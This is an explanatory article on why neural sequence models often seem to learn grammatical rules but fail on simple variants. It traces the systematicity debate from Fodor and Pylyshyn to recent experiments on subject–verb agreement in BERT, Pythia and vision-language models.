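# Brittle systematic generalisation: why neural sequence models learn a rule for most cases and fail on simple variants

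## What would it mean for a neural network to have learned a rule?

Brittle systematic generalisation is a pattern of behaviour in neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences. A network gives the right output for most inputs that a rule covers, as if it had learned the rule, but fails on an input that the same rule plainly covers too. Suppose a network continues "the dog" with "runs" and never with "run", and does equally well with "eats", "sleeps" and a few hundred other common verbs, but rates "the dog lollop" as more likely than "the dog lollops". English subject–verb agreement does not depend on how common a verb is. A person who knew the rule would get "lollops" right on first meeting the verb "to lollop", so the error casts doubt on whether the network was following the rule when it produced "runs".

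"The dog lollops" is a simple variant because it falls under the same rule as inputs the model gets right and differs from them only in ways irrelevant to the rule. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over such variants since the 1980s. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a small network that its developers had trained specifically to recombine words. In many of the miniature languages where it interpreted one made-up command correctly, it failed on a command that differed by a single word.

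### Sequence models and how they learn

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the activity it receives and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which are the network's only lasting memory.

A sequence model is a network that takes in items in order. Many sequence models are language models, which predict the next word. Given "the dog is chasing a red", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training needs no human labels, because the text supplies the answer. If the next word is "ball" and the network gave it probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Some models, such as Google's BERT,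 learn to fill in a blanked-out word from the words on both sides of it. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, describes what these models come to "know" as a side effect of prediction. The error measure contains no term for subjects, verbs or agreement. A common verb may also affect the weights thousands of times during training, while a rare verb does so only a handful of times.

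Other sequence models map one whole sequence to another, such as a sentence to its translation or a command to a series of actions. They learn from pairs of inputs and correct outputs.

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) reviews the main network designs. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and computes a new internal state from that word and the previous state, so the state has to retain information about a subject until the network reads the verb. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, which are learned values that control how much stored information each unit keeps and how much new input it takes in. For sequence-to-sequence tasks, engineers often join an encoder network that reads the input to a decoder network that produces the output. An attention mechanism lets the decoder use the encoder's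 state at every input word, giving some words more weight than others. The Transformer uses attention instead of recurrence to connect the words of a sequence. It has largely replaced recurrent networks, and today's large language models are built on it.

As Baroni points out, these designs have built-in biases, since gates and attention favour some solutions over others. But none of them has a built-in slot for "subject" or an instruction to treat all verbs alike, so the network has to learn any such rule during training.

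### Why passing a test may not be enough

Researchers normally test a network on held-out examples, which are kept out of training. If they pick these at random from the same pool as the training examples, the test is in-distribution, meaning that both sets cover the same range in the same mix. A good score then rules out memorising whole sentences, since the network has never seen the test sentences, but it rules out little else. A network that had stored a separate fact for each common verb ("runs" with a singular subject, "run" with a plural) would pass a test made of new sentences with the same verbs, and so would a network with a general rule. Their scores would differ only on verbs for which the first network had stored no fact, such as "lollops".

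SCAN, a miniature command language that Baroni built with Brenden Lake, shows how little novelty a random test can contain. Its 20,910 commands map onto sequences of actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. One randomly chosen test command was "look around left twice and jump right twice". The training data did not include this command, but it did include both halves, alone and joined to other phrases. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that even with 98 per cent of the training set withheld, every test command without a conjunction still appeared in the training data, on average eight times. A learner that stored such phrases whole and could join two of them would score well without learning what "twice" does to an arbitrary verb.

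In a more stringent version of the test, the training set includes "run twice" and "walk and look", but contains "jump" only by itself. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". A system with the rule "*x* twice means do *x*, then do *x* again" could easily follow these commands. Baroni compares this to a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice".

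### Systematicity and three kinds of generalisation

Systematicity means that anyone who can handle one combination of parts can also handle its recombinations. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. A learner shows compositional generalisation when, after training on some combinations of known parts, it correctly handles new ones, such as "jump twice".

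Experimenters make combinations new in several ways, and the results can differ a great deal between them. Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a position where it never appeared in training. For example, "Mary" might appear in training only as an object, as in "John saw Mary", and the network then has to interpret "Mary saw John". Structural generalisation means using a known phrase structure in a new position. If every noun with a prepositional phrase attached comes after the verb in training, as in "Ann saw the cat on the mat", the test might put one in the subject position, as in "The cat on the mat saw Ann". Length generalisation means applying a rule to sequences longer than any in training. English allows "super-good" and "super-super-good", and a learner trained on only these two should be able to interpret the word with five supers.

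How hard a test is depends on what the training data contained, and the literature has often been imprecise about this. Vegner and colleagues recommend Robert Hadley's 1994 scale of systematicity. A learner with weak systematicity handles new sentences only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, if the training data contain the same structures. Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training, which is lexical generalisation in the sense above. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a weakly systematic learner cannot generalise to longer sentences, because a longer sentence must put at least one word in a new position.

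Philosophers also use "systematicity" more broadly. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, argues that the narrow debate about recombination has obscured the richer ideal of a body of thought that is consistent, coherent and economical in its principles. Experiments on sequence models almost always concern the narrow sense, which comes from a single paper.

### The argument of 1988

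In the mid-1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could not be the right account of thought.

They start by observing that someone who learns a language from a phrase book can learn any part of it without the rest. Such a learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this kind of gap. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John.

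People who understand one sentence can understand others built from the same parts because they know the grammar. Suppose that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and a person who has mastered the grammar can understand all four. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would help with another no more than knowing the word "rabbit" helps with the word "tree".

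Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the point from language to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They argue that the best explanation is that the two mental representations share their parts, as the two sentences do, and that mental processes operate on those parts. They call such a system classical. In the connectionist models they had in mind, a single node might stand for a whole thought, so a network could have a node for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John". One could also build a network that infers P from statements with one, three or five conjuncts but fails with two, four or six. If minds worked this way, such gaps should be everywhere. Real minds do not have them, so Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. At most, a network might be the hardware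 on which a classical system runs.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reduce the argument to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A four-line lookup table handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient device for a language so small. But a table can contain any subset of the four sentences, so there are sixteen possible tables, counting the empty one, and four of them contain exactly three sentences. If every mind in a population has all four sentences and none has only three, the table format doesn't explain why.

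Suppose a grammar has the rule that any name may come before R and any name may come after it. With one name it produces one sentence, and with two names it produces four. A more contrived grammar might have separate lists of the names allowed in each position. The number of sentences is then the length of one list times the length of the other. With two names, that gives one, two or four sentences, so the grammar can produce exactly three only if someone adds a special exception.

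A connectionist could stipulate that every network with an aRb node also has a bRa node. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply and argued that stipulating the pairing does not explain it. They said the theory has to supply a mechanism that enforces the pairing, and that the only known mechanism was a classical one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Hadley objected to the systematicity argument against neural networks because a classical system does not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin demanded that systematicity follow from a theory as a matter of natural law, and neither kind of architecture meets that standard. David Chalmers also objected that if the argument held for all neural networks, it would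 hold for those that implement a classical system, and presumably for the brain.

Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can have gaps, but observe that someone has to complicate its rules to create them. An unstructured network can have gaps without any added complexity. This difference in defaults is a good reason to expect networks to have trouble with simple variants, but it is far from a proof that training can never remove that trouble.

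### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky rejected the conclusion but accepted much of the premise. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that systematicity comes more or less automatically in symbolic systems but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out part of how a network could achieve it, in work that began as a response to the 1988 attack.

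The difficulty is to record who did what. One earlier proposal used a separate feature for "John as agent" and another for "John as patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that two such features have no more to do with each other than either has to do with having a handle. Smolensky's method builds both from common ingredients. It represents each role (agent, patient) by a list of numbers, or vector, and each filler (John, Mary) by another. To bind a filler **f** to a role **r**, the network multiplies every number in **f** by every number in **r**. The result is their tensor product, **f** ⊗ **r**, whose entries are the products *f*ᵢ*r*ⱼ. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

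"John loves Mary" = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

To represent "John loves Mary", let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the agent role (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (−0.8, 0.6). The verb has its own role, omitted here for brevity. Adding the outer product of John and the agent role to that of Mary and the patient role gives a grid of four numbers, with −1.8 and 2.6 in the top row and 0.4 and 2.2 in the bottom row. Each number mixes contributions from both people, but John can be recovered by multiplying each row by the agent role and adding up. This gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1 for the top row and 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2 for the bottom. The patient role recovers Mary in the same way. Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one. For "Mary loves John", the network uses the same four vectors but swaps which person is paired with which role.

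So a network state can have constituents without looking like a written sentence. Smolensky did not want networks merely to imitate symbolic programs, because he thought they would then be just as brittle. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012), a later statement of his position, shows that a single linear transformation can compute certain functions on symbol structures in one parallel step. These functions can be described symbolically, but the network does not compute them by a step-by-step procedure over symbols.

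The reply shows that a network can represent structure in this way, but not that a network trained on ordinary data will learn to. Smolensky chose the scheme by hand, and in 1990 he judged existing learning methods too weak to discover representations of linguistic structure on their own.

### Behaviour and what explains it

Knowing that a network behaves systematically doesn't tell us why it does. Even the four-line table behaves perfectly. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do the same, but they asked why minds always do. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that recent claims to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge rest on behaviour alone, including a claim for meta-learning for compositionality, in which a network practises on many small artificial languages.

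A behavioural test can suggest that a network has learned a rule when it hasn't, or miss a rule it has learned. In an example Vegner and colleagues take from animal psychology, an animal is shown two red shapes and then chooses between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Choosing the blue pair suggests that the animal understands "same", but Michael Young and colleagues found that some animals were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained, without reasoning about relations. Infants, on the other hand, may fail a test because they are distracted, even though they have the ability being tested. A network that fails might likewise have well-structured representations in one part but lose their benefit in another. Telling these cases apart requires examining the network's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This could also settle the old dispute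 in an unexpected way, because in Vegner and colleagues' view, a network that passed a sound test without structured representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Saying that a network has learned a rule can mean that it gets simple variants right, whichever words fill the slots, and that its errors do not depend on features the rule ignores. A stronger claim adds that a single internal process handles all those cases, which would explain the consistent performance and justify trusting the network on untested cases. Neither claim requires perfection. As Goodale and Mascarenhas remark, a person may stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of a bad experience with somebody called Bill, without anyone doubting that the person knows the grammar.

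Natural language complicates even the weaker standard, because it is only partly compositional. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died, and "the man kicked over the bucket" cannot mean that. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms as exceptions that leave the general argument standing. But idioms are part of the data for a network trained on real text, and a network that always built meanings from parts would get them wrong. Artificial languages such as SCAN avoid the problem because they have no idioms. Subject-verb agreement in English largely avoids it too, because almost any verb that replaced "leaks" in "the bucket leaks" would also take its ending from the number of "bucket".

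## Does a model that gets subject–verb agreement right know the rule or only the words?

The usual test of agreement compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two forms of one verb. For example, a researcher blanks out the verb in "The section ___ nothing to the information", and the model passes if it gives "adds" a higher probability than "add". If the model reads only from left to right, the researcher compares the two forms as continuations of "The section", or compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences. Random guessing would be right half the time. Only the order of the two probabilities counts, so a model can pass or fail on a verb that it would almost never produce in that sentence.

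Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested small LSTMs on agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. A network trained specifically to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural was wrong 0.83 per cent of the time. A network trained only to predict the next word was wrong 6.78 per cent of the time, more often than a network that saw only the nouns. They concluded that word prediction alone does not teach agreement. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got better results from larger, carefully tuned LSTMs and made the test stricter. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might pick "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To rule this out, they built grammatical but meaningless "nonce" sentences by replacing every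 content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". English accuracy fell from 81.0 per cent on the original sentences to 74.1 per cent on the nonce sentences, where always choosing the more common verb form scored 42.5 per cent. In Italian, Hebrew and Russian, the networks scored between 80.8 and 88.8 per cent on nonce sentences. The networks could evidently handle grammatical number without help from meaning, though they did better with it.

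### Three hypotheses about BERT

These experiments did not track how often each verb appeared in a network's training data. To do this, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained their own BERT models from scratch in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, using Wikipedia text containing 2.3 billion words and punctuation marks. They could then count every word in the training data and, later, change how often words appeared.

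They set out three hypotheses about what BERT might be doing:

- An idealised symbolic learner classifies each noun and verb as singular or plural and applies one rule, that the subject and the verb must have the same number. It never misclassifies a word, and word frequency makes no difference to it.
- An item-specific learner has no such categories. It stores which words have occurred together, so it can choose "adds" after "section" only if it has met that combination. For a new combination it has to guess.
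- A symbolic learner with noisy observations has the categories and the rule but sometimes puts a word in the wrong category. If it has classified "run" as singular, it will produce "the dog run" by applying the correct rule to a wrong fact.

Testing a model on pairs of words that never occurred together in training can expose an item-specific learner. Frequency effects would rule out the idealised symbolic learner, but either of the other two kinds of learner could show them.

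Wei and colleagues tested BERT on 23,298 natural sentences and about 7.5 million nonce sentences. They made the nonce sentences by combining 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 sentence frames, in the singular and the plural. A typical one is "The cities of chaperones play a long history". One of the researchers tried 154 of the nonce sentences and chose the wrong verb form once, through carelessness. BERT's error rate was 3.2 per cent on the natural sentences and 16.8 per cent on the nonce sentences.

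The table splits these errors by whether the subject and verb had ever appeared in the same training sentence. It also gives the error rates of two simple strategies. One always picks the more common verb form, and the other picks the form that occurred more often with that subject.

| Errors (per cent) | Natural, pair seen | Natural, pair unseen | Nonce, pair seen | Nonce, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
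| Commoner verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Commoner subject–verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A model that had learned agreement only for particular subject–verb pairs would have to guess on pairs absent from its training data. BERT's error rate rose by only two percentage points on nonce sentences, which is good evidence that it represents number in a form that carries over from one pair to another. But both words in each pair had appeared separately in training, sometimes thousands of times, so the result doesn't show how BERT would handle a word that had rarely appeared.

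### When the wrong form is the common one

Research on children's language suggests that a common form reduces errors where it is correct and causes errors where a rarer form is correct. Wei and colleagues found both patterns in BERT. On nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2 per cent when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in training as the incorrect form. When the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

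Such imbalances are normal in English. "Combat" appeared 102 times as often as "combats" in BERT's training data, partly because it is also a noun. The plural form of most verbs is also the infinitive, as in "to avoid". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that The Pile, a large dataset for training language models, contains "avoid" about 19.2 million times and "avoids" about 879,000 times, a ratio of 22 to 1. The ratio for "understand" and "understands" is about the same. A model can therefore see a verb often and still be strongly biased against one of its forms.

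Such a correlation could have other causes, since common forms also tend to be common relative to their competing forms. Wei and colleagues separated the two factors by retraining BERT. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen transitive verbs from the training data, then put back a controlled number of sentences and trained a new model for each setting.

To vary absolute frequency, they gave the singular and plural forms equal counts, from 1 to 10,000 occurrences each. Errors fell steadily as the counts rose. BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to use its number reliably, although one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough in principle to show that "dax" is plural. The sentences they put back made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so the amount of training can hardly explain the improvement.

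To vary relative frequency, they fixed the count of one verb form at 100 or 1,000 and changed the count of the other, giving ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When the other form was more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose count was fixed. Nothing else of importance differed between the models, so verb frequency itself must have affected BERT's choices, which means BERT is not an idealised symbolic learner.

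### What the probes show

If BERT is a noisy symbolic learner, which has the rule and errs only by misclassifying words, its agreement errors should match its classification errors. Wei and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity.

One probe used BERT's representation of the blank where the verb belonged to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural verb. It could succeed only if BERT had found the subject and registered its number. Another probe used BERT's representation of a verb, with the subject blanked out, to predict whether the verb itself was singular or plural. Wei and colleagues trained this probe on other verbs and tested it on the 60 controlled ones.

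When absolute frequency varied, the probe results fitted the noisy symbolic learner well. The verb probe made many errors on rare verbs and few on common ones, while the subject probe's accuracy hardly changed. The sum of their error rates was close to BERT's error rate. BERT therefore seems to know the agreement rule but not to have learned that some rare verbs, such as "combats", are singular.

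Raising the relative frequency of the rival form, by contrast, increased BERT's agreement errors but had no clear effect on the verb probe. The probe could still detect whether the correct form was singular or plural, but BERT chose the more common form. Wei and colleagues suggest that BERT may have the rule but frequency may override it, or that BERT may not have the rule in these cases.

Word frequency could override agreement even when a network has probably identified the subject's number correctly. Suppose that a verb's plural form is 100 times as common as its singular, and that the network assigns a 95 per cent probability to a singular subject being singular. If it weights each form's frequency by the probability that the sentence calls for that form, the singular gets 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the plural gets 0.05 × 100 = 5. The wrong form therefore scores more than five times as high.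 Training a network to predict words encourages this weighting, which would still produce the right verb if the network assigned a 100 per cent probability to the subject being singular. This is only a possible mechanism, and the experiment did not test it.

More generally, a probe can show that a network contains information but not that the network uses it. The probes' errors and BERT's rose and fell together, which suggests that BERT's choice of verb depended on the information the probes detected. Showing this would require altering that part of BERT's activity and checking whether the verb changed. The retraining experiments are therefore stronger evidence about what causes the errors than the probes are about the rule.

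### Why noun frequency may not matter

A year earlier, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested several hundred nouns for people and animals in three Transformer language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, on ten tasks covering subject–verb agreement and the choice between "himself" and "themselves". For each task, they put each noun in 500 sentences and chose the other words at random. Noun frequency explained no more than 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores, although the most common nouns were more than 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

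The two findings are compatible, mainly because they concern different words. Yu and colleagues varied the subject, which the model reads, while Wei and colleagues varied the verb, which it predicts. A preference for common words directly affects the predicted word, but the subject is the same in both versions of the sentence. Yu and colleagues noted that they had not studied verbs.

Their scoring method would also have hidden the effect of an imbalance between verb forms. For each noun, they measured the difference in log probability between "the horse walks" and "the horse walk", and between "the horses walk" and "the horses walks", then averaged the two differences. Suppose the subject's number adds 3 to the log probability of the correct form, and a general bias adds 4 to that of "walk". The singular sentence then scores 3 − 4 = −1, which is an error, and the plural sentence scores 3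 + 4 = 7. The average is 3, the same as with no bias, so the noun gets a good score even though the model fails on every singular sentence with that verb.

This study also would not have revealed a difficulty confined to words with only a few examples, because even its rare nouns occurred on the order of 100 times. Wei and colleagues' models had already learned a verb's number at about that frequency.

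Yu and colleagues also gave BERT and GPT-2 the invented nouns "wug" (singular) and "wuz" (plural) and continued training on just five sentences. After training on sentences like "The wug is small", both models did about as well as they did with real nouns, but sentences with an ordinary verb, such as "The wug walks", helped less. Five sentences are probably easier to learn from in a short burst of extra training than when scattered through billions of words, so this doesn't contradict the finding that BERT needed 10 to 100 examples for verbs.

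Across tasks and models, performance was consistently worse on some nouns than on others, and some of those nouns were common. If a model can learn a noun's number from five sentences, thousands should be enough. Yu and colleagues considered whether the models had learned these nouns and then forgotten them, but forgetting should affect rare nouns most, and the errors did not follow that pattern. A perfectly general rule would apply equally to every singular noun, so this variation counts against the models having learned one, even though frequency doesn't explain the variation.

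### Changing the rest of the sentence

Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and verb in their nonce sentences. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) replaced all the content words, tested 10,000 sentences of each structure, and reported the results for each structure separately. BERT did nearly as well on nonsense as on meaningful sentences when the structure was simple, as in "The window fails". Its accuracy fell close to chance when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb.

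BERT also did badly on one simple structure, as in "The prisons insist the surprise happens", but its accuracy recovered when Lasri and colleagues added "that" after the first verb. Without "that", the noun after a verb might be its object, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". BERT seems to have relied partly on what it had learned about particular verbs to choose the right reading.

A further experiment replaced one word position at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Replacing the subject, which determines the verb's form, had little effect on BERT's accuracy, but replacing words close to the verb could lower it much more. In a sentence like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", changing "chase" should not affect whether "runs" is correct, yet changes of this kind lowered accuracy considerably. BERT also often did better on sentences from its own training data than on meaningful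 sentences it had not seen.

The error rate on nonce sentences averaged 16.8 per cent but probably varied widely between structures. BERT's handling of agreement depended little on vocabulary in short, clear sentences, but in harder ones it relied on familiar sequences of words. Lasri and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, and people might also get some of them wrong. They add that some linguists regard human grammar itself as a mixture of abstract patterns and patterns tied to particular words, in which case some dependence on vocabulary would not mean that a model lacks grammar.

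### Rare words and their spelling

BERT is an old model by now, and in this study it received verbs in an unusual form. Language models process text as tokens, which are units from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "strategists" is split into pieces, here "strategist" and "s". Wei and colleagues could score only verb forms that were single tokens, so they added whole forms to BERT's list. Their models therefore received "add" and "adds" as two unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that the two forms differed only by a final "s".

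In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) built a test around rare words, including words that occurred once in training and forms that never occurred even though another form of the same word did. They applied it to 16 models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. One task tested meaning by swapping two words between sentences, which produced sentences such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat". The agreement task swapped the singular and plural of a noun, so that "The strategist analyzes" became "The strategists analyzes". It also covered pairs such as "this" and "these".

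Rare words reduced accuracy on meaning much more than accuracy on agreement. Between the most common and the rarest words, accuracy on meaning fell by 32 percentage points in the models trained on 10 million words and by 29 points in those trained on more. Accuracy on agreement fell by 13 and 8 points, respectively. In the models trained on more data, agreement scores were no longer significantly correlated with word frequency. The rare word in these sentences was the noun, so the result extends Yu and colleagues' finding to much rarer nouns, although agreement accuracy does fall somewhat for the rarest ones.

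Spelling explains part of this resilience. Algayres and colleagues trained versions of the same Transformer on characters, word pieces or whole words. The smaller the units, the better the models did on grammar, and the character-based models lost little accuracy on rare words. A model that receives the final "s" of "strategists" does not have to learn the noun's number from the sentences it appears in. The ending is a legitimate clue, which people use too, but a model that relies on it may have learned less about rare nouns than its score suggests.

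Verbs should benefit in the same way. A model that splits "lollops" into pieces could recognise the "s" even if the verb never appeared in its training data, so low frequency may have a weaker effect in such models than in Wei and colleagues' BERT. They listed access to spelling among their open questions. Splitting words would help less with a verb like "avoid", because both forms are common enough to be single tokens, even though one is far more common than the other.

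*FreqBLiMP* (2026) suggests that rare words can even make some sentences easier. It tested seven large language models on agreement across a relative clause containing a noun that differed in number from the subject. That noun lowered the models' scores by a median of 24.3 percentage points with common words, but by only 17.1 points with the rarest words. A plausible reason is that common words have strong associations, some of them misleading, that rare words lack.

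A model's errors on unlikely verbs may also rarely appear in its writing. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found agreement errors among low-probability verbs but not among high-probability ones. Pythia therefore rarely makes such mistakes in ordinary text, unless someone sets it to choose improbable words more often. This makes fluent output weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. A forced choice between "combats" and "combat" can reveal errors that thousands of generated sentences would not.

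### How word pairs can lead to a rule

Hobbs and McCoy (2026) argue in *Collocational bootstrapping* that a learner may need sensitivity to particular words in order to learn a rule. They trained small Transformers on an artificial fragment of English with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each in a singular and a plural form. The nouns in each training sentence were all singular or all plural, as in "the singer by the dancer sings", so the examples never showed whether the verb should agree with its subject, the nearest noun or the first noun.

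The only clue was that each verb appeared with some subjects more often than others. Hobbs and McCoy controlled the strength of this clue with a parameter α, making the frequency of a verb's *r*th most common subject proportional to 1/*r*^α. Each verb had 30 possible subjects in training. At α = 0, all of them were equally common. At α = 1.4, the most common made up about 40 per cent of the verb's subjects and the next about 15 per cent. In the most extreme case, each verb had a single subject.

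They then tested the networks on new subject–verb pairs in sentences where the other nouns had the opposite number. Networks trained with low values of α did badly because their training data had not shown which noun the verb should agree with. Those trained with high values had tied verbs to particular subjects and could not extend the pattern to others. Accuracy was nearly perfect around α = 1.4, where word associations helped the networks identify the subject and the pairs were varied enough to prevent memorisation.

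Hobbs and McCoy also analysed speech addressed to children and found a best-fitting value of 1.43. They warn against reading much into the match, because their artificial language was so simple and because children and networks trained on such speech still make agreement errors. Their experiment does show that a network can use statistics about particular words to learn a pattern that covers new pairs. The general pattern can also come first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that when GPT-2 small learned a construction, it treated words according to their class before it learned how individual words are used. Some of the word-specific behaviour in a finished model may therefore have built on a general pattern learned earlier.

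### Nouns learned from pictures

Invented words can test whether a model knows a rule, but the sentences that introduce them usually reveal the answer. For example, a model that has read "The wug runs" has already seen "wug" next to a singular verb. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this problem by teaching new nouns through images. They used two versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes in both images and text. One has about 2 billion parameters and the other about 4 billion.

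They added two new tokens, labelled "wug" and "wugs" for convenience. The model had no access to the spelling, so it could not use the "s". One token was paired with pictures of a single imaginary creature and the other with pictures of two, in otherwise identical captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The researchers trained only the two lists of numbers that represented the new tokens and froze the rest of the model, so it could only handle the new nouns' grammatical number with mechanisms it already had.

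They then compared singular and plural verbs after the new nouns, in sentences with up to three other nouns in between. The smaller model chose correctly 74.4 per cent of the time, averaged over 50 training runs. With pictures of a different creature it scored 67.4 per cent, and with plain pink blobs 69.5 per cent. These scores are well below those for real nouns but clearly above chance. A learner that knew only which nouns and verbs had occurred together would have had no basis for choosing between the verbs.

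The new nouns' representations also moved as expected during training, with "wug" moving towards the region of real singular nouns and "wugs" towards that of real plurals. Besides probing the model, Studdiford and Misra changed its internal activity. Using only real nouns, they had already found changes that switched the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The same changes generally worked on the new nouns, and the researchers detected no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text.

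This is the most direct evidence so far that a network can treat number as a property of nouns in general and use it to choose a verb. It comes from two fairly small models of one family, in one language, tested on verbs that appeared in their training data. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could do as well with a verb it had rarely seen in training, or with one whose correct form is far rarer than the incorrect one, where Wei and colleagues found that BERT performed worst.

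## Why do agreement errors appear when another noun comes between subject and verb?

In "The athletes near the bike know", the verb is plural because its subject, "athletes", is plural. The number of "bike" makes no difference, although "bike" is closer to the verb. Linguists call "bike" an attractor, meaning a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. Both people and language models sometimes make the verb agree with an attractor, as in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table".

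In most English sentences the subject is close to its verb, so a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun before it would usually be right. Four versions of the sentence about athletes can distinguish such a model from one that follows the rule. The table also shows what a model would do if it always chose the more common verb form, since verb frequency strongly affected BERT.

| Beginning of sentence | Agreement rule | Nearest noun | Commoner form |
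|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | knows | knows | know |
| The athlete near the bikes | knows | know | know |
| The athletes near the bike | know | knows | know |
| The athletes near the bikes | know | know | know |

Matching the verb to the subject and matching it to the nearest noun give different results only when the two nouns differ in number. Each of the two shortcuts gives the correct verb in two of the four combinations of singular and plural nouns, so a model using either would average 50 per cent across them, the same as guessing.

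### How agreement develops during training

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, James Michaelov and Catherine Arnett scored these cases separately at many points during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. They used ten versions of each size, which differed only in random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. If a pattern recurs across these versions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

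At first the models almost always gave the more common verb form the higher probability. They preferred "is" to "are", which was correct for singular subjects and wrong for plural ones. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects that stood alone or came before another plural noun. It did not rise for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and it fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models' choices now depended largely on the nearest noun. After that, accuracy improved in every condition. With other verbs, whose plural form (such as "admire") is more common, the models went through the same stages but started by preferring the plural.

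The average score hid most of this. When a model switches from using the more common verb form to agreeing with the nearest noun, it starts getting one condition right and another wrong, so its average stays the same even though it now follows a different rule.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learned how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and then patterns over longer stretches of text. Verbs that the models process in two pieces, such as "admires", generally went through these stages later, which fits this account because a model needs both the noun and the first piece of the verb to choose the ending. The details varied between verbs and seeds, and the smallest models were less stable. The study was exploratory, and it leaves open whether the final improvement came from a general rule or from ever longer word patterns.

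Fully trained models do more than make the verb agree with the nearest noun. In Studdiford and Misra's test of nouns learned from pictures, every noun between subject and verb was an attractor, so a model that followed the nearest noun would have got every sentence wrong. Both models stayed above chance even with three attractors, but their accuracy fell with more attractors, so the intervening nouns still had some influence.

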